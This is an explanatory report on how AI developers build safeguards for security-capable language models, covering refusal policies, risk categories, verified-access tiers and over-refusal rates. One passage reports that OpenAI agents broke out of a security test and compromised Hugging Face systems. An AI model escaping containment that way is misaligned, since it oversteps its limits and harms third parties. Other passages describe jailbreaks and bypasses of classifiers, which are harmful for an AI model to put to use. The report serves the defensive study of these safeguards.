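# Safeguards for security-focused language models: authorization checks, refusals with safe alternatives, and defensive answers

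## What security-focused models do and what their safeguards must decide

Security-focused language models read and write code well enough to help people find, test and repair weaknesses in software. Some are general-purpose models that are good at this work, and others are models that developers have trained further for it. The same skill would also help someone break into someone else's computer, so developers add safeguards. They check who the user is, train the model to decline certain requests, run programs that monitor traffic, and limit what the model can access.

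Security work starts with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is the code or steps that use such a flaw. Researchers search programs for vulnerabilities, and one that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and they keep to an authorized scope, meaning the systems, methods and dates the owner has agreed to. Incident responders work out what an intruder did after a break-in. Malware analysts take hostile software apart to learn how it behaves. Security work also includes writing patches, which repair vulnerabilities, and checking that they work.

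Nearly all of these tasks can also help attackers. Finding flaws in code is a step toward either patching or exploiting them, and a penetration test can use exactly the same commands as an intrusion, differing only in that the system's owner has permitted it. Such requests are called dual use because they can serve defenders or attackers, and the request alone does not show which. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a repair and a private report to the software's maker, or to an attack on a system that runs the software. The word "my" does not show that the user owns the code, since anyone can paste in someone else's.

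Developers also cannot easily leave the dangerous skill out. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic attributes the security strength of its Claude Mythos Preview to general coding ability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find vulnerabilities in it. The ability has grown fast. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into deliberately weak systems to retrieve a hidden string of text, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI sent the maintainers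 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but a criminal group could have used the same results to attack systems.

### One request, two possible senders

In an invented example, a hospital employs an in-house security tester. Patients book appointments and read their results through a web portal. The hospital also keeps a staging server, a copy of the portal with made-up patient records, where staff try out changes first. The portal software has a known flaw, and its maker warns in a published notice that an outsider could use it to run commands on the server without a password. A patch is available, but installing it means taking the portal down for a night. Before doing that, the head of IT wants to know whether the flaw can be exploited in the hospital's set-up. The version number alone doesn't settle this, because a setting or a firewall may already block the attack. She gives the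 tester written permission to test the staging server, and nothing else, for two weeks. The tester pastes the notice into a language model and types, "Write code that shows whether this known flaw can be exploited on our staging server."

A thief who wants the hospital's patient records can type that same sentence and paste in the same public notice. The sentence may include claims that the sender is a tester with permission and that the records are made up, but it doesn't prove them. So the safeguard's designer has to settle who is asking, whether the owner has agreed to a test of this machine, and how much damage the answer could do if the claims are false.

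The damage depends on uplift, what a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. If working code for the flaw already circulates in common testing software, the model saves the thief a few minutes. If only the notice exists, the model may save him days of skilled labour. Opinions differ on how much current models add. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that some security experts argue many of the vulnerabilities AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit, but that the speed of discovery worries officials and business leaders.

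The damage also depends on the form of the answer, and the model has options between full compliance and a bare refusal. It can produce lab-safe output, which means a demonstration limited to an isolated test system and a harmless effect. It can use defensive pairing, which means giving information about an attack together with the means to detect, block or repair it. Or it can refuse and redirect, which means declining the harmful part and offering a safer way to achieve the legitimate aim, such as checking the portal's version and settings without attacking anything.

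### Two errors

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A wrongful refusal, also called an over-refusal or a false positive, blocks a legitimate request. A harmful answer gives real help to someone who means to attack without permission. In the invented case, a wrongful refusal leaves the head of IT without her evidence and may leave the live portal unpatched for longer, while a harmful answer gives the thief code to attack the hospital. The developer is more likely to learn of the wrongful refusal, because the tester will complain the same afternoon, but may never hear about the thief.

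When a safeguard can judge only the text of a request, a stricter rule reduces harmful answers but increases wrongful refusals. Developers sometimes openly choose the stricter side by keeping a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), written two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might stop legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to security. Defenders were already facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). To reduce both kinds of error at once, a developer needs either a safer form of answer or evidence from outside the conversation.

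### General models, permissive variants and open weights

The response the tester gets depends heavily on which system she uses. Most people use a general model with its safeguards on, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers also make variants that refuse less, and offer them to users whose work they have checked.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced offensive help, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. It completed 2.0% without the filters that normally screen its traffic, a version available to approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters changed almost nothing, so the refusals of these requests came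 from the model's own training, and it took different training to remove them.

The test is OpenAI's own and covers only the most sensitive tasks, so it cannot show how often ordinary defenders are refused. It also measures whether a model will help, not how well it does the work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, the hospital tester's kind of task, but worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to shorter, less detailed reports.

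The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer has no accounts to check or traffic to monitor, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. By November, some researchers were complaining that limits on hosted models put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports this complaint secondhand from TechCrunch, without any measurements. The reasoning is still sound, because a refusal prevents less harm when an equally able model elsewhere would have answered.

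### The layers at which a safeguard can act

With a hosted model, the developer can intervene at several points between the tester's first login and the weeks after her test.

- At the account, the developer checks who the user is and what work they do. A programme that relaxes safeguards for users who pass such a check goes by the name of trusted access.
- At the request, a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Blocking is not the only option: OpenAI sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, as it explains in its *Cyber Safety* documentation.
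- In training, the developer teaches the model itself to turn down clearly malicious requests and to prefer safer forms of answer.
- At the tools, software limits what the model can do when it acts on its own rather than merely writing text. A network rule could let it reach the hospital's staging server and no other machine.
- In later review, staff and automated systems look through past activity for patterns that no single request reveals, and close accounts. This comes too late for the first victim but may spare the next.

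An authorization gate is a check that the user must pass before the model helps with offensive security tasks. It can apply to the account, the request or the tools. At this gate, the user would show the hospital's written permission.

Developers stack these layers because each one can fail. People look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. The most valuable are universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for security misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Other layers must still catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. Limits on tools can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing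 AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

### From refusal alone to verified access

OpenAI decides how strong a model's safeguards must be based on the model's capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given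 only a broad goal.

A High model needs strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model's designation helps determine how carefully OpenAI must guard it, but not whether it should answer the hospital's tester. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and objected that a model might enormously strengthen human attackers well before it automated anything.

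OpenAI first applied the High safeguards on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Testing by Irregular, an outside security firm, suggests that the model was a borderline case. It was strong on bounded tasks such as explaining vulnerabilities but completed none of the longer attack scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

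On the same day, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that gives more help to users who have established their identity. OpenAI said that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for people working in good faith, because intent is hard to read from a request. Refusal training and monitoring stayed in place, and the pilot added evidence about the user from outside the request, which they lacked.

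Anthropic went further in April and released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI responded the same month with GPT-5.4-Cyber and a plan to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin said, according to Axios. Both companies had stopped relying on the model to judge strangers by their words, but Anthropic chose its users, while OpenAI let them apply. A hand-picked list is easier to supervise but would probably have left out the hospital, which runs critical software without building any. Open enrolment could let the hospital in, but it would also mean many more identities to check and many more accounts that could be stolen.

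By June, Anthropic was combining the approaches. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the upper capability level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September it announced that it had designated Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had built a complete attack on a hardened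 browser, one that ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a web page. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI therefore both set the threshold and decided whether it had met the conditions for crossing it.

OpenAI made Astra broadly available on 3 September but initially limited its advanced security functions to a small group of testers. In November, it gave a second model, the more permissive GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating and released it only to selected customers it had already vetted.

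## Sorting requests by risk

Checking who a user is achieves little until the developer has decided which requests call for a check. The first design task is therefore to write a policy that sorts security requests into those anyone may make, those that require proof, and those the model should always refuse. The policy's wording matters because developers use it to derive training examples for models and classifiers.

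### The four categories for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published such a policy in July 2026, when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service after a suspension in June. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of security work and lists the activities in each.

| Category | Representative entries | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of physical equipment, writing or debugging malware, evading security software | Block for everyone |
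| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one compromised machine to the next, security assessments of industrial or payment systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, gathering public information about a network, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
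| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, reading logs, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic accepts that all security skills are dual use, including those it prohibits. It prohibits an activity if it has little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to very great harm. The prohibited list also includes command and control (the hidden channels through which an intruder directs compromised machines), copying stolen data off its owner's systems, attacking the internet's routing and naming systems, and manipulating medical devices. The hospital's tester therefore could not ask Fable 5 to change an infusion pump's dose over the network, no matter who had authorized her.

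High-risk dual use covers routine penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system, gains higher privileges and moves on to other machines. Only the tester's identity and authorization distinguish this from a real attack. Anthropic did not yet have good enough controls to restrict such work to the right people on Fable 5, so it blocked the whole category. In July, it therefore blocked requests from penetration testers as well as ransomware authors. Proof of identity and authorization could eventually give testers access, but Anthropic recognised no proof that would justify allowing ransomware requests.

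Low-risk activities serve defence more often than attack, and benign ones carry little or no chance of abuse. Fraud without malware, cheating in games and bypassing captchas fall outside the scheme. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

### OpenAI's grouping by job

OpenAI's guidance for the GPT-5.5 generation starts from the customer's job and describes three groups of work: secure software development, such as reviewing and patching code; defensive operations, such as malware analysis and checking that patches work; and authorized offensive testing, such as penetration tests and exploit development. OpenAI's access levels roughly follow these groups. Ordinary GPT-5.5 is for secure development, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access is for defensive operations, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is for offensive testing.

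None of these groups includes forbidden work, which OpenAI covers in a separate abuse policy. That policy forbids compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. It also forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond what was authorized. Under OpenAI's written rule, permission decides whether work is allowed, but Anthropic's Fable 5 list rules out some techniques even with the owner's permission.

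OpenAI's grouping resembles the way security departments are organised, but some jobs appear in more than one place. Malware analysis is listed under both defensive operations and offensive testing. OpenAI describes threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network, as a defensive operation, but its table of access levels assigns it to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic classes threat hunting as benign. The hospital tester's request is just as hard to place because it describes both validating a vulnerability, for which Trusted Access should be enough, and developing an exploit, which needs GPT-5.5-Cyber.

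### Benefit, severity and uplift

Developers draw these boundaries by weighing how much an activity helps defenders against how much it helps attackers, how severe the harm could be, and how much uplift the model provides. Anthropic's lists give the results but not how much each factor counted. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) try to make the weighing explicit. Most of them work at Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

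Security experts wrote a collection of prompts for them, from harmless to plainly malicious, and rated each on its technical content while ignoring what the sender claimed to want. The team then looked for pairs of similar prompts that seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the scales until they separated the pairs. Five scales survived:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out.
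- Offensive risk is the harm to expect if the sender means to attack.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the answer.
- Defensive benefit is the protection that the answer could add.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such a request.

Requests about the same codebase can fall at different points on the first scale. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common web vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for a vulnerability found in the scan contributes meaningfully, because that is the main technical work. If the model also finds live targets and runs the exploit against them, it has automated nearly the whole attack.

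Offensive risk depends heavily on the target. One of the prompts asks the model to reconfigure a hospital's backup power so that it switches on late under certain conditions, which could kill people. For similar reasons, Anthropic lists industrial, telecom and payment systems separately in its high-risk category.

Technical complexity is a rough measure of uplift, because an answer full of expert knowledge adds more to what a novice could do alone. Such answers also help defenders, and a hospital with one tester gains more from them than a bank with a large security department.

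Linder and colleagues judge harm one answer at a time, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage, but they add up the benefit over everyone who sends similar requests. Refusing a task that defenders do every day therefore loses more benefit than refusing a rare one.

Sorting requests by topic alone would miss much of the difference in risk between them. The paper compares two requests to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both under the same heading. The experts rated the Windows request low-risk, quite common and within an apprentice's ability, and the Cisco request medium-risk, quite uncommon and requiring an expert. Anthropic's high-risk list has one entry, "persistence", for keeping a foothold on a machine, and a classifier that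 applied it literally would treat both requests alike.

The team also objects to sorting by stated purpose. Three leading models received two requests that differed only in their opening lines. Both asked for the same actions, including collecting passwords from a company's cloud storage and deleting the audit logs, but all three models refused one request and complied with the other. Although a claim of good intent proves nothing, a declaration of bad intent is informative because few people with an honest purpose would invent one. By ignoring both in their ratings, the experts discard one of the few useful signals in the text.

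The framework leaves the thresholds to the developer. A very cautious developer might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while others could combine all five scales. The ratings are expert opinion. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the skill a task required, and their estimates of frequency reflected where each had worked. Linder and colleagues have not shown that a classifier can reproduce the ratings. Because each rating covers a single request, an attacker could also divide an attack into requests that all score low.

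### Uplift and the moving boundary

Anthropic's rule on "high-uplift vulnerability finding" sorts requests by how much uplift they give. Under the July scheme, searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find is high-risk dual use, while finding those that other models or tools can already find is low-risk. A request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a model that finds the same flaw, even if the wording, the code and Fable 5 stay the same. An attacker then gains nothing by using Fable 5 to find the flaw, but a defender who uses it still gets a chance to repair it.

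Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging component. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards to find the flaw at that time, and no other tool could have found it, Anthropic would consider that a serious failure. The same bypass today would score zero for severity, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies this reasoning to a real incident. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. By the uplift test, the incident was minor, although Anthropic made the comparison itself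 and had an obvious interest in returning its model to service. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that this would interrupt routine coding more often.

The rule is also hard to apply because a classifier has to act before or during a search, when nobody knows how obscure the flaw will turn out to be. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by aiming to block the search for very complex vulnerabilities, the sort that usually only top experts identify. The baseline also depends on other companies, since each capable model they release with weak safeguards reduces the uplift from every rival model. The boundary for any particular flaw will tend to loosen over time, but a more capable new model is a reason for tighter limits because it may find flaws that nothing else can.

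Anthropic relaxed its limits on flaw-finding as its models improved, although that logic would call for tighter ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, every user may search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that vendors usually ship. In September it extended the permission to Fable 5.1, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates the security capabilities of Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of that strength.

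The justification had shifted from uplift to whether defenders or attackers benefit more. People with a program's source code are often its developers and can fix what they find, while people who search a binary often do so because they lack the source. This argument works well for private code, such as software the hospital wrote for itself. It is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can download the source as easily as maintainers can. Users probably noticed the looser classifiers, since SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected roughly 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

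### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic lets users find flaws more freely than it lets them write exploits. Security professionals have long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic notes that the US government agrees. An attacker who starts from a discovered flaw or a published patch still has to turn it into working code. Anthropic tries to make attackers do that work themselves by blocking automatic exploit generation.

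Tests with the safeguards switched off suggest that finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are partly separate skills. Anthropic gave its models open-source programs and asked them to find a vulnerability and then exploit it. Opus 5 caused at least a crash on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 took full control of the program on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from a Firefox test, in which Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. However, the models in that test start from known crashes, so it is weak evidence of how well they find new flaws.

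The gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them may not last. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Once a model can do both, only its safeguards stop it from exploiting the flaws it finds, and an attacker can take a finding from a guarded model to an unguarded one. Treating requests to find flaws differently from requests to exploit them still makes attacks slower and more expensive, especially for people who could not write the exploit themselves.

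It doesn't serve the hospital's tester well, because the flaw she is testing is already public and an exploit is the most convincing proof that her server is vulnerable.

### Hard cases

Testers regularly practise defence evasion (getting past antivirus software and other monitoring) because organisations that pay for these tools want to know what they miss. Anthropic acknowledges this but prohibits defence evasion on Fable 5 because it is common in real attacks and has a high potential for harm. The uplift can also be large. Linder and colleagues place a request to simulate an attack that evades detection at their highest level of expertise. The hospital would learn something useful from such a simulation, but a method that defeats its antivirus would probably defeat the same product everywhere else.

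Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering as benign, even though it involves studying attack code. The author of a malicious program learns little from an explanation of what it does, while a hospital defending against it learns which files to look for and which connections to block. Anthropic prohibits improving, modifying or debugging the same program. The file may be identical in both cases, so a classifier has to identify what the user is trying to do with it. It also has to distinguish taking a compiled program apart to understand it from searching one for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic blocks.

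Safeguards can interrupt even benign security work. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic warned unverified users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and invited professionals whose work the classifiers blocked to apply for access.

### Six requests from one hospital

Suppose the tester and her colleagues send Fable 5 six requests under the July scheme. The placements below follow Anthropic's lists, but its classifiers could sort a given request differently.

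| Request | Category and likely answer | Missing fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How do we install the patch for this portal flaw?" | Benign: allow | Almost none, short of a declared wish to do harm |
| "This file came from an infected ward computer. What does it do?" | Benign: allow | Whether the sender wants to stop the program or reuse it |
| "Which of the hospital's systems can people reach from the internet?" | Low-risk: probably allow | Whether the sender works for the hospital or is choosing a target |
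| "Find vulnerabilities in our appointment software." | Low-risk or high-risk: allow some searches, block others | Whether other widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities |
| "Write code that shows whether this known flaw can be exploited on our staging server." | High-risk: block | Whether the owner has permitted a test of that server |
| "Change this malware so that our antivirus misses it." | Prohibited: block | None about the sender; a request for a rule that detects the malware would be benign |

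The sender cannot supply all of these facts. Only the developer can compare its model with others, so the tester cannot show that her search for vulnerabilities is low-risk. For the exploit request, she does have the missing fact, which is written permission, but Fable 5 had no way for her to present it. Pointing out that common testing tools already contain code for the flaw would not have helped either, because Anthropic makes an exception for low uplift when users look for vulnerabilities but not when they want exploits.

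### What later programmes changed

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the rules in force that July, already allowed verified users to apply to have blocks on high-risk work lifted. Prohibited work stayed blocked even after approval.

In August, Anthropic added a consideration missing from the four categories, which was how much access users have to the model. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that risk is highest when users can prompt a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a particular product, such as a patch or an alert. Its Claude Security service began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code and return findings with suggested repairs, without letting those customers prompt the model directly. This single-purpose tool could now run a search that Anthropic would have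 blocked in conversation with Fable 5.

In October, Anthropic made a larger revision, replacing its single exemption with three levels of access. The *Cyber Verification Program* now divides the old high-risk category among them. Defense Access covers confirming vulnerabilities, Red Team Access covers exploit development and penetration testing, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

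Anthropic also rewrote the list of what it forbids to everyone, at least within this programme. The new list includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Most of these are outcomes, whereas the Fable 5 list was largely techniques. Defence evasion and malware development no longer appear by name, and Red Team Access includes imitating real adversaries and building offensive tools, which would be difficult without some evasion and malware. But Anthropic presents the list as incomplete, so it may still forbid both.

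The access the hospital's tester needs depends on how she frames the task. If she asks whether the flaw is real on her server, she is validating a vulnerability, and Defense Access may be enough. If she asks for code that breaks in and runs commands, she is developing an exploit, and the hospital would have to qualify for Red Team Access.

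## Verifying users and organisations

An access programme helps a developer decide whether to trust users before they send a request. Applicants prove who they are and describe their security work. The developer then decides how far to relax the safeguards, on what conditions, and when to withdraw the permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse. It relies on them alongside its other safeguards.

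### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations its strongest model, Claude Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for professionals who applied. Glasswing had about 50 members in April and roughly 200 after an expansion in June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a single programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

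Each organisation submits one application, which must come from an owner or administrator of its account, so the hospital's tester can't apply on its behalf unless she has one of those roles. The applicant needs physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. The organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its security team does. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

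| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Tests of power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers; the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
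| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security the applicant must attest to | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | The Red Team rules, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer under current demand | None |

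From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login for Defense Access, meaning a login method that a fake login page cannot capture. It also stops accepting long-lived API keys there, which are strings of characters that programs send to identify themselves. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the service that runs it and receives a short-lived credential. The rules for the Red Team tier are not entirely consistent. Applicants attest that they replace their keys every week, but they must turn keys off altogether to switch the tier on in Anthropic's developer console.

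Defense Access takes little more than proof of identity and a description of the work. For Red Team Access, an in-house team has to supply:

- proof of the organisation's security programme, such as a recognised certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year;
- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size;
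- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance;
- members with certificates in offensive security, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted test report.

A commercial testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and provide a recent redacted document or client reference.

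Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. The applicant must show that it is authorised to test systems of this kind and list the tasks it can't complete at the Red Team tier. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

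While applicants for the upper tiers wait for a decision, Anthropic gives them access to any lower tier they qualify for. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Reviews can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning under the original programme and approved that afternoon.

On most products for organisations, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the tier to particular staff or to a separate workspace. At the two upper tiers, every administrator counts towards the cap in the developer console. If the organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit.

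### The hospital's application

The tester's request counts as both validating a vulnerability and developing an exploit, so the hospital has to choose between two tiers, and the choice matters in practice.

Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and the hospital could expect an answer within days. The tester might still run into blocks. When Anthropic ran a benchmark of multistage operations at that tier, blocks occurred in most trials.

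The Red Team tier would explicitly cover exploit code, but Anthropic intends it for teams whose core work is offensive. A lone tester who also reads logs and checks patches may not appear to fit that description. The hospital would also have to attest to background checks and network controls that it may not have. Even if the review met its two-week target, it would use up the head of IT's two-week permission. The hospital would do better to apply for Defense Access first and find out whether it can answer the question with a harmless check.

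Hiring an outside firm would shift the paperwork to that firm, which would need its own tier and then a second approval to use Claude on client work.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few partner organisations. It added more tiers in April, when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). That model could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code, and OpenAI offered it first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

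GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview, which OpenAI described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Even approved defenders could not use it to steal credentials or write malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. By late November, they gave the following access:

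| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a separate approval |

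Blue users therefore get nothing extra on Astra or on any of the listed models from GPT-6.1 onwards, even though they have proved their identity. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed safeguards on Astra to Blue.

OpenAI has also narrowed who can use Red. At the August launch, it described both levels as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had access to Red as an exception.

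OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November. It planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Later that month, however, access still required the separate approval. Customers who already had the older GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using that model through OpenAI's programming interface until 1 February 2027.

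As at Anthropic, approval alone doesn't relax the safeguards. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and recent versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have a switch that is off by default. A tester can leave it off for ordinary programming and turn it on for a security task.

The hospital's request fits Red more clearly than it fits Anthropic's upper tier. In June, OpenAI listed "vulnerability triaging and validation" under the middle level of Trusted Access. Its November description of Blue still includes triage (sorting reported flaws by urgency) and checking that patches work, but it places "exploit validation or development" under Red. A hospital with only Blue could use the model to assess the published notice and test the patch, but the model might refuse to write the demonstration.

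IBTimes Australia notes that Google competes with Anthropic for security customers, and Google's cloud service is also one of the ways organisations can access all three of Anthropic's tiers.

### Changing the filters or changing the model

Developers can relax safeguards by changing the filters around a model or by training a version that refuses fewer requests.

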